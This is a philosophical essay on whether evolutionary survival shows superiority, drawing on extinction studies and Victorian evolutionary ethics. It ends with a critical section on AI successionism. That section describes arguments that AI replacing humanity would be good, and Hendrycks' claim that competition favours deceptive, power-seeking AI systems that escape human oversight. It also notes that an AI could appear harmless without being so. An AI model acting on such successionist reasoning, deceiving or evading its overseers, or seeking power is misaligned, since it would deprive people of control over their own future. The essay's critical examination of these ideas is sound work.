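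The traits that usually protected molluscs largely failed to do so at the end of the Cretaceous. Jablonski reports in *Lessons from the past* that local abundance, the number of species in a group and the geographic range of individual species had little effect on which groups of marine invertebrates survived. Groups with a wide overall range were still more likely to survive, as in all the major extinctions. Some traits also happened to help in both normal times and major extinctions. For example, plankton with a resting stage could wait out bad conditions.

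Later work broadly supports the contrast. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* finds that a wide geographic range protected marine animals strongly in ordinary times but less in mass extinctions. It also finds that the traits that mattered varied more from group to group during mass extinctions. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* finds that different traits predicted survival in ordinary times and in mass extinctions.

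A mollusc group could therefore survive many storms, cold spells and new predators because its species had drifting larvae, and then lose that advantage in the next mass extinction. Its record would be good evidence that it can withstand such storms, cold spells and predators. Even a group that survives a mass extinction may then dwindle or disappear, a common outcome that Jablonski calls "dead clade walking" (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants).

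### Bad genes or bad luck

The palaeontologist David Raup spent much of his career asking whether extinct species had been inferior or merely unlucky. In *Extinction* (1981), an earlier and more technical paper than the essay, he tested whether luck alone could have killed the trilobites. These armoured sea animals dominated the Cambrian fossil record and died out about 250 million years ago.

Raup first assumed that trilobite species split and died out at the same random rate as other marine invertebrates. If that rate is *λ* per million years and the group starts with *a* different species, the chance that the whole group has died out after *t* million years is (*λt* / (1 + *λt*))^*a*. He estimated a rate of 0.09, a starting number of 6,000 species and a period of 350 million years, which give a chance of less than one in 10^80. He also simulated random catastrophes that killed species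 regardless of their traits, and these did not eliminate such a large group either.

The disappearance of the whole group becomes plausible, however, if trilobite species lasted just 14 to 28 per cent less time than other species. Raup concluded that bad genes explained the trilobites' extinction better than bad luck, given what researchers knew at the time. This supports the claim that survivors are superior, because a small difference in durability can decide the fate of thousands of species over hundreds of millions of years. But the calculation does not identify what made trilobite species shorter-lived, and it can't show that the cause would have been a weakness in other conditions.

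Raup later put more weight on luck, but the dinosaurs illustrate a third possibility besides "bad genes" and "bad luck". In western North America, 50 of 117 genera of land and freshwater vertebrates died out at or near the end of the Cretaceous, including all 22 genera of dinosaurs. If each genus had independently had the average 43 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 22 would have been less than one in 100 million, so the extinction was selective. Yet dinosaurs had lived alongside mammals for about 140 million years, and Raup found no hard evidence, apart from their extinction, that they were inferior, so whatever doomed them need not have been a handicap before the impact.

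Raup argued that successful species can die out because natural selection can prepare a species only for stresses that come often enough to affect which individuals reproduce. A tree may evolve to withstand forest fires, but not a kind of disaster that happens once in 50 million years. Raup estimated that an event killing at least 30 per cent of species occurs about every 10 million years. If such events come at random, a species that has existed for 4 million years has about a two-thirds chance of never having faced one. The organisms that survive the rarest disasters are likely to be those with features that evolved for other reasons but happen to help.

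The order of events in the fossil record also counts against the idea that each period's survivors beat their predecessors. Darwin supposed this when he imagined living species exterminating those of the Eocene. Raup cites the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who observed in 1944 that one dominant group usually dies out before another becomes abundant. Ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles shaped like dolphins, disappeared millions of years before whales evolved. Mammals stayed mostly small until the large dinosaurs were gone. In such cases the later group filled an empty place without having to compete for it.

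Raup did not think all extinction was random. He allowed that selection of the kind Darwin described may be common when extinction rates are low, and that researchers may miss patterns because the record is incomplete. His 1993 paper, *Extinction from a paleontological perspective*, says only that in much extinction survivors have "no recognizable superiority over victims". Tikhonov and colleagues' results suggest that some superiority becomes recognisable when thousands of genera are compared, but that it is a poor predictor of whether any one genus will survive.

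### Arms races and progress

The case that survivors are superior is stronger when a lineage keeps facing the same kinds of enemy. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that predators and prey can evolve as if in an arms race. Where cheetahs hunt gazelles, faster gazelles leave more young. As gazelles get faster, faster cheetahs are favoured too. Over many generations, both may become better runners.

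Geerat Vermeij, a palaeontologist who studies shells, made a similar case from fossils in *Evolution and Escalation* (1987). As crabs and fish evolved to crush shells with more force, and some snails evolved to drill through them, more of their prey had thick shells, narrow openings or spines. This is measurable progress, because a thicker shell of the same material takes more force to break.

Jablonski lists the escalation of shell defences among the trends that continued through the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous with little disruption. Other trends suffered setbacks and then resumed, and some surviving groups never recovered.

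But better equipment does not necessarily make an animal safer. If crabs' claws get stronger as fast as snails' shells get thicker, a modern snail may be no more likely to survive than its ancestor was. This fits Tikhonov and colleagues' finding that steady growth in toughness adds almost nothing to their model. Arms races may keep improving weapons and defences without lowering the average risk of extinction, because each side's improvement makes the other's environment harsher.

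The improvement is also specific to the enemy. A shell that resists crabs gives no protection against acid water, and building it uses food that could have gone into eggs. A defence may also decay once the enemy disappears, as happened to the late yeast's immunity to its ancestor's toxin.

In *Full House* (1996), Gould challenged the broader claim that evolution tends towards complexity. He argued that the trend is largely an illusion that comes from looking at the most complex organisms and ignoring the rest. According to *The Problems of Evolution as a "March of Progress"* in Sapiens, he thought the Earth had always been in an "Age of Bacteria" because bacteria are so numerous and affect other life so much.

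His explanation was that life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, so it could spread only toward greater complexity. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at level 0, and at each step every lineage is equally likely to move up or down one level, except that a lineage at 0 that would move down stays there. After ten steps, we should expect about 250 lineages at level 0, more than at any other level, and about one at level 10. That one lineage would raise the maximum by ten levels even though greater complexity gave no advantage.

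This model shows that a rise in maximum complexity is not evidence of superiority, but it doesn't rule out another cause for a trend like thicker shells. If a trend is only the result of lineages spreading away from a lower limit, those that start well above the limit should move down as often as up. If most of them move up, something is pushing them, and for shells, predators are a good candidate. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea proposed tests of this kind in the 1990s.

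Dawkins replied to Gould that we should measure progress by how well a lineage suits its own way of life, not by complexity or resemblance to humans. On that definition, I think Dawkins is right that arms races produce real progress, and Gould is right that such progress does not place organisms on one scale. A snail lineage that has evolved an excellent shell has become better at resisting crabs, but this does not put it ahead of bacteria, which were never in that arms race.

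### Winners that wipe themselves out

An arms race at least leaves both sides better equipped. Selection can also favour a type whose success destroys the population it lives in.

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that cooperates when food runs out. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains that tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority turn into tough spores. The spores can grow again when food returns. The other cells either die or keep their ordinary form. Some mutants, called cheaters, form few spores on their own because they lack something the process requires. But when mixed with normal cells, they exploit what those cells contribute and form more than their share of the spores.

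Suppose cheaters leave twice as many spores per cell as cooperators in each cycle of starvation and regrowth, and the total number of spores is proportional to the cooperators' share of the population. If one cell in a hundred is a cheater at the start, cheaters are a majority after seven cycles and 91 per cent of the cells after ten. By then the population produces less than a tenth as many spores as it did at first. The cheaters have been fitter than the cooperators in every cycle, but they have nearly eliminated the cells they depend on.

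In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put real cheaters and normal cells through repeated cycles of this kind. The results depended on the strain. Some cheaters stayed common without doing much harm, and others caused the population to crash but persisted. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the normal cells survived, while in others the whole population went extinct.

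In the mixtures that died out, anyone predicting the cheaters' future from their past wins would have been misled. The cheaters kept winning in each new cycle under the same laboratory conditions. But their rivals were part of their environment, so each win made the next environment worse for them. Natural selection favors the type that outreproduces its rivals, even if that type can't live alone.

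Ordinary competition can have the same effect without specialised cheaters. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, mixed pairs of strains drawn from nine natural strains that all formed spores well alone. In most pairs, the two strains harmed each other and produced fewer spores in total, sometimes so few that the population died out. Whether a strain won depended more on its response to the other strain than on how well it formed spores alone.

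These collapses are not inevitable. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which repeated exploitation led to the evolution of a cooperative strain that suppressed the cheaters, probably by releasing a substance that inhibits them. Cooperators in the wild may also survive because cheaters can destroy one patch of bacteria without reaching the next. A population in a single flask has no other patch from which to recover.

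## Does success in survival make anything morally better?

The cheating bacteria were fitter than the cooperators in every cycle, but nobody would call them morally better. People are more tempted to call the winners morally better when the winners are animals they admire, or themselves. Many Victorian readers of Darwin believed that evolution raises the moral standing of whatever survives. Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", saw that survival alone does not make anything good, and he offered a premise to connect survival with goodness.

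### Spencer's ethics

In *Good and Bad Conduct*, a chapter of *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer began with ordinary uses of the word "good". A good knife cuts well and a bad umbrella lets in the rain, so "good" seems to mean well adapted to some end. He thought the same was true of conduct. People call a man's conduct good when it preserves his own life, helps him bring up his children or helps others to live fully, and they praise helping others most.

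Spencer believed that animals achieve these ends better as they evolve. A cod has to spawn a million eggs for two to reach breeding age, while a bird feeds and guards a small brood. Humans care for their children even longer and also help people outside the family. He concluded that the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct.

Spencer did not think that winning was good regardless of how it was achieved. He measured life by its "breadth" as well as its length, because an oyster can outlive a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish hunts, hides and explores while the oyster filters water. He also thought that conduct falls short of its highest form whenever one creature lives by destroying others, so by this standard a conqueror who outlasts his victims has not behaved well.

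Spencer then asked what people assume when they call life-preserving conduct good. He argued that someone who thinks life is a misfortune should blame conduct that prolongs it. Pessimists and optimists disagree about life, but he thought both judge it by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. He concluded that more evolved conduct is better only because it produces more life and life is pleasant on the whole. He compared people who value good conduct purely for its own sake to a miser who has forgotten that money is for buying things.

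The philosopher G. E. Moore examined this reasoning in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He pointed out that more life does not guarantee more pleasure, even if every life is worth living. A thousand people who each have one unit more pleasure than pain have a total surplus of 1,000 units, while a hundred people with a surplus of 20 units each have 2,000. If pleasure is all that matters, the smaller population is better, though it contains less life. Spencer therefore had to show that more evolved life is always pleasanter, or else admit that he valued the quantity of life for its own sake.

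The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, wrote in an 1892 essay that pain had increased with every advance in the scale of evolution (quoted in Goslee, 2004, *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*). Natural selection has no general tendency to spare animals pain. If agony makes an animal avoid fire, and so helps it to breed, selection will preserve its capacity for agony.

Large numbers don't guarantee pleasant lives either. The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. The pig gets food and shelter in exchange for an early death, and Stephen thought this a good exchange for the pig. Whether he was right depends on how the pig lives. Farmers can raise large numbers of pigs in orchards or in crowded sheds, and on Spencer's own premise, large numbers are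 good only if the pigs' lives are pleasant.

### "Fittest" and "best"

In his May 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley traced much of the confusion to the word "fittest". It suggests "best", which he said has a "moral flavour". But what is fittest in nature depends on the conditions. If our hemisphere cooled again, plants might become increasingly stunted, until the fittest survivors were lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the tiny organisms that turn snow red. If it became hotter, the Thames valley might support only creatures that flourish in a tropical jungle.

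Moore made a similar argument. Darwin's theory explains why some forms of life outlasted others, and if the Earth cooled and a species "which we think infinitely lower" outlasted us, the theory would explain that equally well. So "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of "the fittest to survive". Moore noted that people had also described the spread of Europeans at the expense of Native Americans as the survival of a higher race, and his only comment on the evidence was that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us".

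He also separated natural selection from what Spencer called evolution, a movement from lower to higher. Natural selection is a law about what will happen under given conditions. The movement from lower to higher, if there has been one, is a historical event that depended on conditions that happened to be right. Under other conditions, the same law would produce the opposite movement or the extinction of humanity.

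Someone who believes that survival makes an organism better could accept all this and say that, in a frozen world, lichens would be the best things alive. Biology can't refute this person, who has the facts about lichens right, so we have to ask what justifies calling them "best".

### From "is" to "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. For example, grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England, but this does not imply that anyone should be pleased about it. That conclusion also needs a premise about what is worth having. Goslee cites a 1995 version of this rule from Paul Thompson, who wrote that any argument for a moral claim must have a moral claim among its premises. Facts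 still matter under this rule. The fact that a trap causes pain is a reason not to use it, given that pain is bad.

Moore's "open question" argument, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, challenges definitions such as "morally better" means "better at surviving", which would make the conclusion follow from the facts without the missing premise. He argued that whatever definition of "good" someone offers, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. Nobody who understands the word "bachelor" wonders whether bachelors are unmarried, but a person who knows exactly how well grey squirrels survive can still wonder whether it is good that they do. Moore concluded that "good" expresses a different idea from any such definition.

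Philosophers disagree about this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), an influential objection is that two different ideas can pick out the same property. People understood the word "water" long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even though the word "good" doesn't mean that property. Moore's defenders reply that the idea of water is the idea of whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves science to discover what that is. They deny that the idea of goodness leaves a similar question for science to answer.

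Moore's argument and Hume's apply to different claims, though Goslee treats them as the same. Against someone who argues from the facts of survival alone, a critic needs only Hume's point that a moral premise is missing. Moore's open question argument matters when a defender says that the missing premise is true by definition. Even then, the critic can do without it, because if "better" means only "better at surviving", calling the grey squirrel better gives nobody a reason to want grey squirrels.

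### Could worth consist in surviving?

A defender can accept Hume's point and supply the missing premise. The strongest version is that a thing's moral worth is nothing more than its success in surviving. A more cautious version is that survival is evidence of worth, as a wet pavement is evidence of rain. Such evidence is fallible, since the pavement may be wet because someone washed it.

If survival constituted worth, Australia's rabbits would have lost most of their worth when myxoma virus killed most of them, although they were the same kind of animal as before. Smallpox is a harder case for this view. The virus infected people for many centuries before vaccination eradicated it in the 1970s, so it would have had a great deal of moral worth until then. Someone who equates survival with worth can accept that, but then "worth" no longer gives us a reason to want something to continue, and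 we would need another word for whatever does.

Moore's own theory of value rules out the constitutive view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on properties it has apart from its relations to other things. Fitness is a relation to an environment. Other philosophers, such as A. C. Ewing, have allowed some relations to count, so it is safer to rely on the examples. We might reasonably value a painting more because it is the only one of its kind, but it is much harder to see why an animal should matter more because a certain virus has not yet reached it.

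### Does selection favour kindness?

Moore saw no fallacy in claiming that evolution has in fact produced better things, as long as someone examines the results and shows that they are better. Cooperation and care are the most promising results to examine.

In *Mutual Aid* (1902), the Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued that the species whose members help one another most are usually the most numerous and the most likely to progress. He was answering an essay by Huxley on the struggle for existence. Kropotkin had travelled through Siberia as a young man, and he reported that animals of the same species often survived in harsh country by helping one another. He described thousands of deer gathering from a vast area to cross the Amur together ahead of the deep snow.

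Stephen had already made a related argument against Huxley's 1893 lecture. Huxley had said that moral progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" of struggle, because that process rewards self-assertion and morality requires self-restraint. Stephen replied that the struggle has also always required alliances. If wolves ate all the sheep and sheep ate all the grass, all three would disappear. A bird that deserts her nest escapes many dangers, but if every bird did so, the species would not last a generation. He argued that human morality extends this care to more and more people, and that a society whose members are just and trust one another is better able to compete.

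Selection can favour care as well as ruthlessness. Many birds and mammals care for their young because selection favoured parents that did, and most people would count that care among the best things in nature. Survival might be good evidence of worth if selection produced only traits like this, but it produces other traits too.

But selection has also favoured behaviour that few would praise. Huxley wrote that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876) that if all the moral principles people have ever held developed from more primitive feelings, the fact that a principle developed this way can't tell us whether it is true.

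Spencer objected that moral human beings must be products of the cosmic process, since nothing else could have produced them. Huxley had conceded this in a note to his lecture, where he compared morality to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the machine it regulates. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), thought Spencer technically right but defended Huxley's main point, that where a tendency came from and whether it is good are separate questions.

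Parasites are a particular problem for the claim that survivors tend to be worthy. *Jungle versus Garden* quotes an 1890 letter in which Huxley wrote that natural selection may work towards degradation. His example was the epizoa, parasites that live on the outside of other animals.

*Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs, is a more elaborate case. Its larva swims freely, but after settling on a crab it loses its limbs and grows through the crab's body like a root. It stops the crab from breeding, and the crab then tends the parasite's brood as if it were her own eggs. Selection produced both the crab's care for her young and the parasite that exploits it.

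Many of the traits that decide survival have no moral character. Drifting larvae helped mollusc species last longer in ordinary times, and resistance to squirrelpox helped grey squirrels spread, but neither trait makes an animal kinder or happier.

Survival might still be weak evidence of worth. Suppose half of all lineages have members who care for one another, and 60 per cent of these survive some period, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. A surviving lineage picked at random then has a 60 per cent chance of being a caring one. But we rarely have to guess this way. Once a biologist has watched an elephant protect her calf, or a cuckoo chick push its host's eggs out of the nest, she learns nothing more about whether the animal is caring from the age of its lineage. Moore raised a similar difficulty, that we would have to settle what is good before we could use evolution as a sign of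 it, and would then hardly need the sign.

Some biologists think that success in evolution is more often a bad sign than a good one. According to Goslee, the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams argued in 1988 that Huxley had not gone far enough, and that we should call the cosmic process immoral rather than merely amoral. The examples of crabs and cuckoos can't settle whether success is more often a good sign or a bad one, but anyone who treats survival as evidence of worth has to show that Williams was wrong.

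Stephen first treated survival as a result of moral behaviour, then as a test of what is moral. He asked how any quality that weakens "the vitality of the race" could properly be called moral, and concluded that charity is immoral if it fosters what he called a degraded class. He condemned the methods Europeans had used against Native Americans, but he still regarded their replacement by a larger number of "civilised whites" as a gain, and he thought the most civilised race would inevitably have an advantage. The history also doesn't support his explanation of who survived, because smallpox and measles killed Native Americans in enormous numbers and immunity to a disease is not a moral quality.

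### Richards and his critics

In "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" (1986), the historian and philosopher Robert J. Richards argued that deriving an "ought" from an "is" is not always a mistake. He claimed that selection acting on families and groups has given human beings a disposition to act for the good of their community, and that acting for the community's good from such a motive is what people mean by acting morally. He concluded that, since evolution has made us this way, we ought to act for the good of the community.

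Richards supported the step to "ought" in two ways. He pointed out that we sometimes infer an "ought" from how things are arranged, as when we see lightning and say it ought to thunder. He also argued that every moral system must ultimately appeal to facts about what people accept, so an evolutionary system is no worse off than its rivals.

The thunder example is weak because "ought" there expresses only an expectation, and nobody thinks it is morally wrong if the thunder doesn't come. His other argument is more serious, since moral reasoning does have to stop somewhere, often at judgements most people share. But a shared judgement that cruelty is wrong is already a moral premise, so an argument that starts from it does not cross Hume's gap between facts and moral conclusions.

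In a reply to Richards the same year, the philosopher Alan Gewirth objected that evolution has given people hostile dispositions as well as generous ones, so it can't by itself determine which of them we ought to follow. Richards can answer that only the generous dispositions count as moral, but then the definition of "moral" determines which ones we ought to follow, and evolution explains only why people are able to follow them.

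Even if Richards was right, his argument would not show that survivors are better. It was about how creatures like us should behave, whether or not they outlast anyone. A community that wiped out its neighbours would have survived, but on his view, whether it acted well would depend on whether the neighbours counted as part of the community.

Other evolutionary writers have been more sceptical. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson argued that evolution explains why people believe in objective moral duties without making those beliefs true. Nuccetelli writes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists can now claim that their challenge does not depend on defining a moral term in natural terms, or on inferring duties from the course of evolution alone. This makes their position harder to attack, but it does not support the belief that survivors are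 objectively superior, because if nothing has objective moral worth, survivors do not have it either.

### Bridge premises

A bridge premise links a fact about survival to a conclusion about value. There are several such premises, and each implies something that people who praise survivors may not want to accept.

| Bridge premise | What its holder has to accept |
|---|---|
| "Better" means "better at surviving". | The conclusion only repeats that the survivor survived well. |
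| Survival itself gives a thing moral worth. | Smallpox had great worth until people could eradicate it. |
| Whatever can prevail has a right to prevail. | A tiger that eats a man and a man who kills a tiger are equally in the right. |
| More life is better, if life is pleasant on balance. | The survivor must have more life than whatever it replaced, and that life must be pleasant. |
| Worthy things survive more often than others. | Someone must measure worth separately, and the conclusion is only probable. |
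| A just power or law makes the better side win. | Every victory of a cruel conqueror or a deadly disease was deserved. |

The tiger example comes from Huxley, who wrote in 1890 that might and right are the same in nature. He used this to argue against taking nature as a guide to political rights. If both sides of every fight have the same right, that right can't show that the winner was better.

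Huxley had once believed that nature is just. In an 1860 letter, also quoted in *Jungle versus Garden*, he told the clergyman Charles Kingsley that the "absolute justice of the system of things" was as clear to him as any scientific fact. By 1893 he thought that the wicked often flourish while the righteous beg for bread. A religious believer who replies that God will correct these injustices in another life concedes that success in this life does not show who is better.

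Spencer's premise about pleasant life is the most plausible of these, because almost everyone thinks enjoyment is worth something. It also makes survival much less important to the argument. If red squirrels were as numerous as the greys that replaced them and enjoyed their lives more, the reds would be better by Spencer's premise, even though they lost.

### Why survival still matters

Moral worth does depend on survival in one respect, because nothing can remain valuable after it ceases to exist. Anyone who values a species, a language or a way of life therefore has a reason to want it to last and to care about what makes it survive.

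Survival prolongs bad things as well as good ones. A community that adds 5 units of value to the world each year adds 500 in a century, while one that lives by slavery and takes away 5 each year takes away 500. Philosophers disagree about whether value adds up over time this simply, but on almost any view a cruel system is worse the longer it lasts. An early end also doesn't show that something was worth little. If a flood destroys a happy village after ten years, the village was still as good a place to live during those years as one that lasts for a thousand.

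Zoos have kept the Guam kingfisher alive since the brown tree snake wiped it out on the island. Its keepers help it survive because they already think it is worth keeping, even though it could not have survived on Guam unaided.

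## Would AI systems that replaced humanity be superior because they won?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity or take over its role in steering the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium on the idea in New York, whose audience included people from the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If AI systems did replace humanity, a later observer could infer from their survival that they were superior, as people now do with grey squirrels. Most successionists give other reasons for their view, some of them much better.

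### What successionists say

The roboticist Hans Moravec came closest to arguing that winning shows superiority. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was what happened when North and South American mammals met after the land between the continents rose from the sea. He claimed that northern placental mammals, with slightly better bodies and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market.

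The history is less one-sided than that. Opossums, armadillos and porcupines moved north from South America and still live there, and South America's large pouched predators seem to have been dwindling before the northern cats arrived. Moravec used competition to explain why robots would replace people, but his reason for accepting this was kinship. He called the robots our "mind children", built in our likeness, and thought people should give them every advantage and then bow out, as parents do.

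The economist Robin Hanson takes the idea of kinship further in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He argues that, in the general theory of Darwinian selection, your descendants are things like you that you cause to exist and that tend to cause more things like themselves. DNA is only one way to pass on that similarity. Future AIs will inherit our culture, so Hanson counts them as literally our descendants. He accepts that pebbles knocked along by a kicked pebble would also count as descendants, though they are worth little because they soon stop.

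Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit most from us, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to spread in a broad range of scenarios. The last criterion is general robustness, so the ability to survive does count in his judgement. But an AI that wiped out humanity would do very badly on the harm criterion, since our children are our descendants too. Hanson also observes that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants. This may be true, but we would need a moral premise to conclude from it what we should do.

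Elon Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the word meant Musk cared more about human beings than about a potentially sentient AI. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives".

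This is Musk's account of a private argument from 2015. He gave it in a case in which he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue, gave a milder version in *Life 3.0* (2017), in which Page holds that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

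That version assumes that evolution has a direction. The charge of speciesism does not, because it is an accusation of prejudice, like the charge of racism. If it is fair, we should not value a mind less because it runs on silicon, but the charge gives us no reason to value that mind more, whether or not it has beaten anyone.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, has put his view on record at length. In an interview in Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he gives four steps:

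1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented people is inevitable. The fourth step of his argument assumes that intelligence is an advantage almost everywhere. Even if all four steps are true, they amount to a forecast, and Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly.

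Sutton's approval comes from a separate argument. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. He told Patel that the steps were dust and stars, then planets, then life, and now designed things. Plants and animals are replicators; they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designers understand what they make and can change it, which Sutton regards as a great advance.

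The order of the stages does not show that later ones are better. Astronomers expect the last stars to burn out, and few people would call the cold, dark stage after that the best so far. People's understanding of AI systems is a more promising reason to approve of them, but today's systems don't fit it well. Engineers train them on data instead of designing them part by part, and Patel objected that people do not fully understand them.

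Sutton has sometimes sounded closer to saying that power justifies itself. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* summarises an article that paraphrases him as asking why AI that becomes smarter than people shouldn't also be more powerful if it can. It also quotes him as saying, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". But he told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which rules out treating a conquest as its own justification.

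The physicist Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement called effective accelerationism, appeals directly to the direction of evolution. Vox quotes him describing the movement as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But natural selection has no such general drive. Many parasites, for example, have evolved to be simpler than their ancestors.

### Arguments from experience and welfare

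Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. He doesn't base this view on survival. In the talk that Vox describes, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience that people can't imagine, we should let it.

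Faggella thinks an AI must be worthy before it replaces us, and one that felt nothing would fail his test. At the same symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he would accept human extinction because the human spirit would live on in AI systems, which have learned from human text. This view is closer to Moravec's, and it doesn't obviously require the AI to be conscious.

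The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He begins with the principle that if we can give future generations a much better world with a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do so. He thinks people may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits they choose, including ones that make for better lives than ours. He concludes that, because the Earth's resources are limited, we should arrange our own extinction and leave those resources to the better-off creatures.

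Suppose the Earth can support ten billion lives at a time, and that an artificial life would contain 80 units of welfare while a human life contains 50. Replacing humans would then add 300 billion units in each generation. The argument for replacement is strongest if people bring it about by having fewer children, because nobody has to die early and neither the future humans nor the future machines exist yet.

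There are good objections to Shiller's argument. Many philosophers deny that we can compare futures just by adding up the welfare in them. People living now may care a great deal about having grandchildren, so the harm to them may not be small. And if we were wrong about whether the machines were conscious, nobody would be left to notice and correct the mistake. But survival isn't one of Shiller's premises, so his argument would be just as strong if the artificial creatures would have lost any contest with humans.

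*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes only that AIs should take over most high-stakes decisions. These AIs' values would change as they reflected on philosophy, and people would align and thoroughly test them before the handover. Their supposed superiority lies in moral judgement, which might or might not help them defeat anyone.

### Is AI development natural selection?

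The argument from survival also assumes that the AI systems would have won through something like natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they could. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection seem to hold. Developers build many different AI systems, new systems inherit code and designs from old ones, and companies copy the systems that do well and drop the rest.

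Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to determine which AI systems survive. A company whose AI must ask permission at every step may lose customers to one that lets its AI act alone, so human oversight becomes a handicap. He thinks this competition will favour AI systems that behave selfishly, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

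He presents this as a danger and proposes ways to prevent it, including designing AI systems with better motives and building institutions that reward cooperation. If he is right, an AI that won an open competition would probably be morally worse than the systems it beat, because it would be more deceptive and more power-seeking.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes a similar pressure in *The Silent Consensus*. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than human rivals who also use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing, and if this happens across the economy, people will lose control of commerce. Ball considers this vision bleak and thinks many technologists share it but rarely say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies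 do not want to hand power to AI but have no better plan. AI could therefore displace people without anybody judging it superior.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that selection on AI is closer to domestication. They accept that it meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that selection is less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it toward a goal. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that were useful and easy to live with, and aggressive dogs had fewer chances to breed. Likewise, buyers may prefer obedient and harmless AI systems even in a fiercely competitive market.

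Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. The history of Australia's rabbits supports this distinction between supervised and feral systems, since tame rabbits failed to spread but rabbits with wild ancestry overran the continent.

The domestication argument holds only to the extent that breeders can see which traits they are selecting. A farmer can soon tell whether a cow is gentle, but an AI system that understands what its buyers want may be able to seem harmless without being so.

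### AIs that design their descendants

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, April 2026) presents a model that addresses both control and deception. It starts from a result Ronald Fisher published in 1930, which is the best mathematical support for the idea that selection improves things. In Harris's version, if offspring are exact copies of their parents, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Since variance is never negative, mean fitness can't fall. For example, if half a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's mean is 2.5.

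This guarantee disappears when offspring differ from their parents, because mutations can lower fitness faster than selection raises it. An AI that designs its own successor might change almost everything in one generation, so Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaced small random mutations with a branching tree of programs. No line of descent in the tree returns to an earlier program. Each program proposes possible successors with certain probabilities. People can't control what it proposes, but they control how much computing power goes to its descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness in the model.

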